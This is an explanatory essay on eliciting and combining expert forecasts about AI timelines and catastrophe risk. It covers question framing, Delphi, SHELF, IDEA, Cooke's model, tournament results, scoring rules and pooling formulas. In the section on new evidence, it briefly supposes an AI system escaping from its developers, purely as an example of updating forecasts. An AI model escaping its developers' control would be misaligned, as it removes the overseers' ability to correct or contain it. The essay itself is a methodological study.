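It is better to publish the number of refusals next to the aggregate, along with the range of results the refusers' answers could have produced, than to fill in a number for them. Someone who thinks nobody knows the risk does not necessarily think extinction is as likely as not, so entering 50% could misstate their view. Entering 0% would treat an admission of ignorance as confidence that extinction won't happen.

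Experts who refuse to give probabilities have a point, since even AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It defends asking anyway because every policy is an implicit bet on the future, and rough guesses from many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to collect numbers, but a weak reason to ignore people who cannot supply them. A survey could let them give a range instead. Someone who answers "between 0.1% and 30%" admits to knowing very little but still disagrees with the three professors at Chalmers.

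### Years, probabilities and occupations

Similar people also give different answers when the question format changes. In ESPAI, half the respondents get fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and state the probability that machines will reach the milestone within each. The other half get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and state how many years it will take to reach each. In 2023 the fixed-years group gave HLMI an even chance within 34 years (by 2057), and the fixed-probabilities group within 17 (by 2040). The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

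The reason is unclear. The fixed-probabilities version may encourage early dates because asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it eventually will be. The fixed-years version may encourage late dates if people spread their probabilities evenly over the three years offered. Like ESPAI, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gives each respondent one of the two formats.

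The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) is several times larger. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The figures for the first three rounds come from Sandkühler and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
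| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Sandkühler and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Only the HLMI question tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question also comes last, after respondents have given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers, and an occupation they come up with themselves that they expect to be among the last machines can take over.

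The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation. Someone who has just named diplomats as the last workers to be automated will probably base their FAOL date on diplomats, while the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task. The assumption about disruption probably explains less. It could account for the 69-year gap by itself only if respondents thought a war or other disaster was both likely and bad enough to delay research for decades.

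The 2023 round also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, which gives a third way to estimate the date. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which suggests the HLMI answers fit better with what researchers see in their own work. The calculation is crude, because it leaves out acceleration and covers one area at a time.

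Some accounts make the 69-year gap look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents it as a framing effect, but defines HLMI, as an older survey did, as machines that can carry out *most* human professions as well as a typical human. An earlier date would be unsurprising under that definition, because matching humans in most professions is easier than matching them in all. The ESPAI result is puzzling because its HLMI covers every task. Analysts who conclude that the two questions describe the same event can merge the answers into one curve, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each question.

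### Percentages and 1 in X

Changing the answer format has had an even larger effect on estimates of extinction risk (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 report on the XPT, p. 29). The respondents were members of the public, not AI researchers or the tournament's forecasters. People who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

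Few other quantities leave room for a swing of that size. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal compares estimating extinction risk with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows almost nothing about the country can still narrow the answer to about five powers of ten, because it should be larger than a microstate's population and smaller than the world's. The probability of extinction has no such limits, so people may look for hints in the question. If they see a box for a percentage, they may think in whole numbers up to 100, among which 5 seems small. If they see the lightning example, they may infer that rare events have odds in the hundreds of thousands, and an answer of 1 in 15 million makes extinction fifty times less likely than death by lightning. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot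 show which mattered more.

Neither percentages nor the 1-in-X form is clearly the right format. Percentages are clumsy below 1%, where they need decimals. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people also misread the 1-in-X form, and may think a 1-in-700 risk is larger than a 1-in-500 risk because 700 is the larger number. It advises keeping the denominator constant and presenting a figure in more than one format. A survey could do both by asking "how many chances in ten million?" and displaying the equivalent percentage as the respondent types.

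AI Impacts doubts that the finding undermines ESPAI. A researcher who put the risk at one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers are hard to explain as tiny probabilities rounded up. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not. These are good points. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% shows that some people do use small fractions of a percent.

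However, the first two arguments assume that respondents already have a number in mind. Someone with no settled belief may form one based on the question's format, and can sincerely answer 5%. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect, so how strongly it applies to AI researchers is uncertain. ESPAI could test this by giving a random subset of respondents the 1-in-X version.

AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. The difference doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean, but it would greatly affect a pooling method that averages log odds.

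### Why aggregation cannot remove a framing effect

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low, and they cancel more completely in a larger sample. Averaging doesn't remove a framing effect, which pushes most people in the same direction. If a wording adds three percentage points to everyone's estimate, it adds three points to the mean, the median and every weighted average, regardless of sample size.

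A more elaborate pooling rule would not solve the problem. Suppose 100 people all answer 5% in one format, but would all have answered 1 in 15 million in the other. Any sensible rule for pooling estimates of the same quantity returns the number everyone agrees on, so it would return 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second. The answers in one format contain no information about what people would have said in the other.

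Randomly assigning respondents to several wordings at least shows how much wording affects answers, because the groups are alike on average and any difference too big to be chance must come from the wording. The 17-year difference between ESPAI's two date formats is therefore good evidence of a framing effect. The gap between the Harvard audience and the ESPAI researchers, however, could have several causes.

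Random assignment does not show which version of the question produces answers closer to the truth. Combining the groups gives a date between theirs that depends on how many people received each version. If three-quarters of the 2023 respondents had been asked about fixed years, the combined date for HLMI would have been later than 2047, even with no change in anyone's beliefs.

Conclusions that hold under every wording are more useful. The predicted date of HLMI depends on the wording, but the shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 does not. Even the fixed-years group's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both groups combined.

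Researchers can also score answers to questions that will soon be settled and see which format produces more accurate forecasts. They could then use that format for long-range questions, although a format that works for predicting next year's test results might not work for predicting extinction by 2100.

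## Structured methods for eliciting expert judgement

ESPAI respondents answer once, alone, in about 16 minutes. When volcanologists or nuclear engineers need a number they can't get from data, they usually question fewer people for much longer. They also follow a written protocol that specifies what each expert must state, when the experts may talk to each other, and who combines the answers. The four best-known protocols differ mainly in how much they rely on discussion among the experts to improve the estimate.

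### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s so that experts could learn from each other's reasoning without feeling pressure to defer to rank. The experts never meet, and each answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the quartiles and the reasons behind unusual answers, and asks for a new estimate. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports the final median.

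For the five invented experts, whose estimates range from A's 0.1% to E's 60%, the first summary would show a median of 5%, with the middle half of the estimates between 1% and 20%. A and E would have to explain their estimates. If E has noticed a danger that the others missed, they can move their estimates towards E's without knowing that E is a doctoral student and A is a full professor.

Experts can also change their answers because it is uncomfortable to be the outlier. In an early RAND exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth round, the highest was only about twice the lowest. The estimates were never tested, so we don't know whether the panel converged on the right number.

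Delphi tends to improve accuracy on questions whose answers researchers already know. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat the plain average of first-round answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. But many of those experiments asked students almanac questions, which is very different from asking experts about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

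RAND developed the Delphi method for forecasting, but it also works on value questions because it doesn't require a question to have a true answer. Murray Turoff's "policy Delphi", from 1970, is deliberately designed for such questions and aims to set out the opposing positions rather than reach agreement. An ordinary Delphi is riskier for them. If five people rate how bad permanent disempowerment would be and their ratings converge over three rounds, they may have been persuaded by good moral arguments or may have wanted to fit in, and researchers can't use later events to tell which.

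### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings experts together in a room to elicit a whole probability distribution, for instance over the year HLMI will arrive. The experts first read a shared dossier of evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, shows all the curves and asks the experts to explain the differences.

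After this discussion the group has to agree on one curve, even if the experts still hold different beliefs. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything they said, then draws the curve and reads its implications back to them ("this gives one chance in ten before 2030; is that reasonable?") until they accept it. The group therefore combines the experts' judgements itself, without a formula.

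SHELF's group discussion lets experts give a weak argument little weight even when three of them hold it, which an average cannot do. It also gives a confident speaker more influence than any average would. There is little evidence on SHELF's accuracy, partly because people use it where data are missing and may never become available.

O'Hagan and Oakley designed SHELF only for questions of fact, because its imaginary observer has to be impartial. An impartial person can weigh evidence about dates, but can't say how many deaths a year's delay is worth without taking a side. If experts agreed on a curve for that question, it would be a bargain among them, presented as uncertainty about a quantity.

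### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Mark Burgman and other researchers in Australia developed it as a compromise between private estimates and open discussion. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, then a best guess. Starting with the extremes discourages experts from settling on one number too early. If the question is about a quantity, experts also state how sure they are that their range contains the true value.

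The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them. The facilitator's job is to bring out evidence and catch differences in how the experts interpreted the question. After the discussion, each expert gives a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, so E can still answer 60%. Finally, the analyst averages the best guesses.

IDEA had its first large test in the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament. Most superforecasters come from that tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Victoria Hemming and colleagues later tested IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers they could check, and people's estimates were generally better after discussion. These good results come from questions whose answers were a few months away.

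The protocol was designed for questions of fact, and a "plausible range" for how bad something is makes little sense. The discussion would still be useful on a value question, because it could reveal that Farah and Goran mean different things by "extremely bad". Averaging the final answers would need some other justification, since there is no true answer around which individual errors could cancel.

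### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, took a different approach, weighting experts by their performance on a test. Each expert answers the questions of interest and perhaps ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a median, a number that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a number that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts don't need to discuss their answers. The analyst computes two scores for each expert from the test questions, multiplies them to get the expert's weight, and uses the weights to average the experts' distributions.

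An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest.

| Where the true answers fell | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
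| Ines | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Jonas | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Jonas was 90% sure of each range, yet six of the ten answers fell outside. The model measures the mismatch as

mismatch = 2 × N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in a band, *p* is the share expected there, and Σ means adding up over the four bands (an empty band adds zero). Ines gets 1.5 and Jonas 15.0. The *calibration score* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, which a standard statistical table (chi-squared, three degrees of freedom) gives as 0.68 for Ines and 0.0018 for Jonas.

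Calibration alone would reward experts who hide behind enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an *information score* for narrowness:

information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

where *r* is the share of all the values under consideration that a band takes up. On a question about a percentage, Ines answers 20, 50 and 80, which scores 0.23. Jonas answers 45, 50 and 55, which scores 1.76. If those scores are typical of their ten answers, Ines's weight is proportional to 0.68 × 0.23 and Jonas's to 0.0018 × 1.76. Scaled to add up to 100%, that is 98% for Ines and 2% for Jonas. (Many applications also set a minimum calibration score, and Jonas would then get nothing.) If Ines now puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and Jonas puts it at 40%, the weighted average is 5.7%.

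But ten questions is a small sample, so a few near misses on unrelated questions can greatly change the pooled risk. If three of Jonas's six misses had landed just inside the ranges, leaving two answers below and one above, his calibration score would have been 0.31, his weight would have jumped to 78%, and the pooled risk would have been 32%, more than five times its original value.

Performance weights have nevertheless done fairly well. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights, a test that favours performance weights, and in 26 when some questions were held back for scoring. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but scored better overall because their ranges were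 much narrower. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably stay with equal weights.

Cooke's model works only for questions of fact, because on questions of value the analyst has no correct answers against which to score experts. The analyst could borrow weights from a factual test, but that would be hard to defend. With those weights, Ines's view of whether people should accept a comfortable, powerless life would count 49 times as much as Jonas's because she is better at estimating percentages.

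Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, but there are no suitable questions with known answers for testing experts' judgement about it. Volcanologists can be tested on details of past eruptions, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Questions about AI benchmarks are plentiful, but they test whether someone knows how fast AI improves, which is only part of knowing whether people will keep control of it. Questions about past pandemics or industrial accidents would test a different part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

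### The tournament's first results

The XPT is the best available substitute for such a test, because the same people gave forecasts for the next few years and for 2100. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions with horizons of less than three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more.

The design resembles a long version of IDEA. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. In the last stage they could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts once more. Teams also wrote up their reasons, and the Forecasting Research Institute used medians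 as its headline aggregates. The institute designed the forecasting stages for factual questions, but it also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, which depends on both facts and values. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite their very different estimates of the danger.

The first accuracy results came out in September 2025, by which time 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were language models' scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems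 achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. When LEAP asked about a set of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* judges from the next models' results that these forecasts were substantially too low.

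The pattern reversed for green technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen but less accurate about language models.

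Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy on these questions by about one standard deviation, several times more than choosing the right group could have.

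The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. Giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight based on these questions would therefore not change the combined estimate of extinction risk much. With only 38 questions, the results can't rule out a weak link, and questions that resolve in 2030 will give a better test.

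Experts did better on the AI benchmark questions, which might still justify giving their estimates of AI risk some extra weight. People who expect slow progress have less reason to fear a catastrophe this century. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The original question counted only extinction caused by AI, and the follow-up named no cause.) The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the gap seems to concern what happens after AGI arrives. The benchmark questions don't test that, so doing better on them seems to justify only limited extra weight.

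### Paying for honest answers

Accuracy prizes only work if the scoring rule makes honesty pay. A scoring rule is *proper* if people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they actually believe. The best-known is the Brier score, which LEAP uses for probabilities:

Brier score = (p − x)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who believes that an event has a 20% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 0% would raise the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25. If the rule used the plain distance between *p* and *x* without squaring it, saying 20% would cost 0.32 and saying 0% only 0.20, so forecasters would learn to round small risks down to nothing.

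For medians and quartiles, LEAP uses another proper scoring rule, which penalises a lower quartile more for being too high than for being too low, and does the reverse for an upper quartile. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that large prizes for the top few can still push people towards extreme forecasts, because a cautious forecaster rarely finishes first.

Proper scoring rules are of little use for extinction questions. If extinction doesn't happen by the deadline, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, a difference that would be negligible among the scores for ordinary questions. If extinction does happen, no one will be alive to receive a reward. Forecasters would also have to wait until 2100 for their scores.

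In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose *reciprocal scoring* as a substitute for scoring forecasts against events. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other team's median answer. Organisers can score these predictions within days. Karger and colleagues reason that if the teams cannot collude and everyone expects the others to study the question properly, a forecaster's best prediction of what thoughtful people will conclude is their own most thoughtful conclusion. They recommend treating the scores warily, as a "silver standard" beside the gold standard of events.

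The XPT used a version of this for every question beyond 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This made it somewhat easier to pay people for predicting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events along the way, and accurate predictions of other people's forecasts.

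The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction from AI. Among the experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scores, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Among the top superforecasters it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. In a later paper, Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

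This is weak evidence that the low estimates are better, because only five experts were in that top fifth. As a group, the superforecasters predicted experts about as well as the experts did. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing the crowd's mistakes. A forecaster who correctly guessed in 2022 that superforecasters would give the Olympiad gold medal about a 2% chance would have earned an excellent reciprocal score, even though 2% was a very bad forecast.

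This weakness is more serious for value questions. The 2022 proposal would use reciprocal scoring for questions that events can never settle, including which policies are most promising, and the same procedure could just as easily be applied to whether to accept a delay that would lead to a million deaths. On a factual question, the same evidence may guide both the forecaster and the people whose answers the forecaster predicts. On a value question, someone who knows they hold a minority view is rewarded for reporting the majority's view instead. The answers could therefore predict opinion very well while poorly reflecting what the respondents themselves value.

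### What the 23% meant

Another problem with asking about other people's judgements is that readers, and sometimes respondents, mistake the answer for a probability. Some readers and respondents made this mistake with LEAP's scenarios for 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panellists eventually to choose the "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems match or surpass the best human abilities in most fields, and 28% to choose "slow".

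The institute's November 2025 white paper first described the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, because a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute reworded the finding within a month.

The two quantities can be far apart. If a respondent puts the chance of rapid progress at *r*, and expects a share *h* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *f* to choose it even if it doesn't, the respondent should answer

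expected share = r × h + (1 − r) × f

An answer of 23% implies a 23% chance of rapid progress if the respondent expects the panel always to judge correctly. If the respondent expects 90% of panellists to recognise rapid progress and 10% to see it where there is none, the same answer implies a 16% chance. If those expectations are 70% and 20%, it implies 6%.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation during the survey, where the scenarios alone ran to several pages. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, later admitted answering the simpler question about probability. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and rewording the report could not separate them. The institute dropped another question, on AI in school classrooms, from the same white paper because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

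The institute had good reasons to ask about the panel. It can score a predicted share in 2030, but not a private opinion about which scenario came true. Asking about the panel also limits the influence of a stubborn member who will call progress rapid whatever happens. But these reasons don't justify leaving out the direct question. If LEAP collected both kinds of answer, as the XPT did on its long-range questions, the institute could still score the predicted share, and readers would have the probability that most readers thought they were getting.

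## Combining probabilities for a single event

After a survey collects its probabilities, someone has to combine them into one number. For the five invented experts, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the usual pooling rules give results from 1% to 17%. Each rule is right under some assumption about what the experts know, so choosing one is partly a judgement about the experts.

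### The rules

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights *w* are zero or more and add up to 1. They can reflect performance on test questions, as in Cooke's model. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary mean. For the five experts, the mean is 17.2% and the median is 5%.

The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the experts' odds and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of experts:

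pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five experts' pooled odds are 0.0457, or about 1 to 22, which converts to a probability of 4.4%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result. The *logarithmic pool* extends this rule to questions with several possible outcomes. For each outcome, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 100% across all outcomes. On a yes-or-no question with equal weights, it is identical to the geometric mean of odds.

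*Extremising* pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

A factor *a* above 1 makes low probabilities lower and high ones higher. The five experts' 4.4% becomes 1.0% with a factor of 1.5 and 0.045% with a factor of 2.5.

The table shows what happens if A, the most optimistic expert, answers one in a million instead of 0.1%.

| Rule | A answers 0.1% | A answers one in a million |
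|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.12% |

The mean falls by only 0.02 percentage points and the median doesn't change. But A's odds have fallen by a factor of 1,000, so the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of about 4 (the fifth root of 1,000).

### What the experts know

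Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example in which two forecasters' answers are not enough to determine the right aggregate. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees one flip of this coin land heads should put the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters both give this answer, the right aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw separate flips.

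The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3. To reach 4/5, the aggregator has to combine the evidence instead of averaging it. When experts start from the same probability (their *prior*) and each then sees independent evidence, the correct formula is

combined odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds)

Each fraction measures how far an expert's evidence moved their odds from the prior. For the coins, the prior odds are 1 and each forecaster's odds are 2, so the combined odds are 4, a probability of 4/5. Leaving out the division would count the prior once for every expert, an error that *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also warns about.

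If the five experts saw independent evidence, their combined risk depends heavily on the prior they shared. It is about 1 in 5 million if they all started at 50%, 0.13% if they started at 10%, and 95% if they started at 1%. The last figure is so high because C, D and E must have seen strong evidence of danger to move up from 1%. It's hard to say what the prior for an AI catastrophe should be, so this formula is of little practical use here.

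The formula shows that extremising can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible aggregate, and that the weighted average should be moved away from the average forecast for events of that kind, which need not be 50%. Pushing 4.4% towards zero therefore makes sense if the experts started above 4.4%, but if they started at 1%, the estimate should move up.

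*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremising so often works on ordinary questions. The first reason is the shape of the probability scale. If the best estimate is 99%, a careless forecaster can be far too low but hardly too high, so errors drag the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect average log-odds. The second reason is that forecasters who know they lack information sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more information than any member. This affects the mean, the median and average log-odds. A reasoning trace in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows an AI model hedging in the same way, cutting its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

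The right amount of extremising depends on how much information the forecasters share. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and the XPT's forecasters argued with each other for months, so their evidence is far from independent. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated pairs of forecasters who each saw one shared clue and one private clue. No single extremising factor gave the right answer in every round, because the correct adjustment depended on the clues. Baron and colleagues also found groups whose forecasts were already too extreme, so the best factor was below 1.

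The mean is exactly right when the answers describe alternatives of which only one applies. Tammet and colleagues use the example of a question about "Cambridge". If a statement has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the probability that it is true is 55%. Similarly, the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean when one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one.

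The geometric mean of odds is harder to match to a realistic situation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets it as the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of the real experts' evidence. That is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't what someone with all the evidence would believe. The rule would match that person's belief if there were two experts with independent evidence and a 50% prior, and both overstated their log-odds by a factor of two. Five such experts would have to overstate theirs by a factor of five.

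### New evidence and merged outcomes

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties a good one should have. The most important property in favour of the geometric mean of odds is *external Bayesianity*. When everyone agrees how strongly a new piece of evidence points to an event, a rule with this property gives the same result whether the experts update before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled figure afterwards.

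Suppose an AI system escapes from its developers, and all five experts agree that such an escape is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each expert should then triple their odds of catastrophe. The analyst can pool these updated forecasts, or pool the original forecasts and then triple the pooled odds. Either order raises the geometric mean of odds from 4.4% to 12.1% and the median to 13.6%. But the mean is 28% if the experts update first and 38% if the analyst pools first.

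According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian if its weights add up to 1. Extremising by 1.5 makes them add up to 1.5, and the pool loses this property. If the experts update before pooling, evidence that should triple the odds then multiplies them by about five.

The linear pool has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same total whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. Suppose Kavita puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and from a pandemic at 0.1%, while Lars gives the reverse. Neither expects extinction from any other cause, so they agree that the total risk is 10.1%. The mean is 5.05% for each cause, which preserves that total. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% for each, or only 2.1% in total. Applying the logarithmic pool to all three outcomes at once (AI, pandemic and survival) still gives a total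 of only 2.2%. Yet if the survey had asked only about extinction as a whole, the logarithmic pool would have given 10.1%.

The median can fail this test too. In an example adapted from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one of three laboratories is certain to be the first to build AGI, and three forecasters predict which one. Each forecaster gives a different laboratory 50% and the other two 25% each. The median for every laboratory is 25%, so the medians add up to 75%.

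*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can be both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are merged, except the trivial rule of always copying one chosen expert. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out a related theorem for cases with more than two possible outcomes. If the pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and the pool preserves any opinion that all the experts share, then the pool must be linear. With a linear pool, adding pandemics to the list of outcomes therefore can't change the pooled figure for AI.

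Both properties can be disputed. The mean fails the updating test only because its weights stay fixed. If the escape had a 30% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 10% chance otherwise, E expected it more than A did and should get more weight afterwards. Reweighting the experts by the probability each had given the escape raises E's weight from 20% to 33%. The mean is then 38% whether the averaging comes before or after the update.

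Requiring consistency under merging can also discard useful information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon legally resides in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man should ignore that professor's view about the residence as well. A pool that combines probabilities one event at a time, with fixed weights, cannot make this adjustment.

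For AI surveys, consistency under merging seems more useful than external Bayesianity. Surveys often ask about several causes of disaster as well as the total, and readers will add up the parts. When important evidence arrives, the organisers can ask the experts again instead of updating the old aggregate. External Bayesianity matters more to a reader who updates an old aggregate, such as the one from December 2024, to reflect what has happened since.

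### Zeros and extreme answers

The strongest practical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that very low probabilities can carry information that the arithmetic mean of probabilities nearly erases. If A has found a good reason why a catastrophe is almost impossible, it seems wrong for the aggregate to stay at 17.2%. A simulation in the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports this argument. The simulated experts observed the same developing situation at different moments, and the later observers, who knew more, tended to give more extreme answers. Averaging log odds usually beat averaging probabilities.

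But an extreme answer need not rest on strong evidence. The essay itself gives the example of a particular sequence of 20 coin flips. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives that sequence a probability of about one in a million, while someone who gives it 10% is claiming remarkable inside knowledge. Similarly, A might put extinction at one in a million simply because disasters of that size are rare, while E puts it at 60% because of specific evidence about AI.

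Forecasts of a single event can vary widely. In the XPT, seven of the experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. Among the others, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

If one expert answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of 0%, however high the other answers are. An answer of 100% likewise gives 100%, and if both occur the rule is undefined. Adamczewski had this problem with ESPAI's date forecasts, where many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 for nearly every year. Analysts can *winsorise* the answers, replacing any beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The result then depends largely on the choice of limit, as the example of the five experts shows if A answers 0%.

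| Treatment of A's 0% | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Leave A out | 10.6% |
| Replace with 1% | 6.8% |
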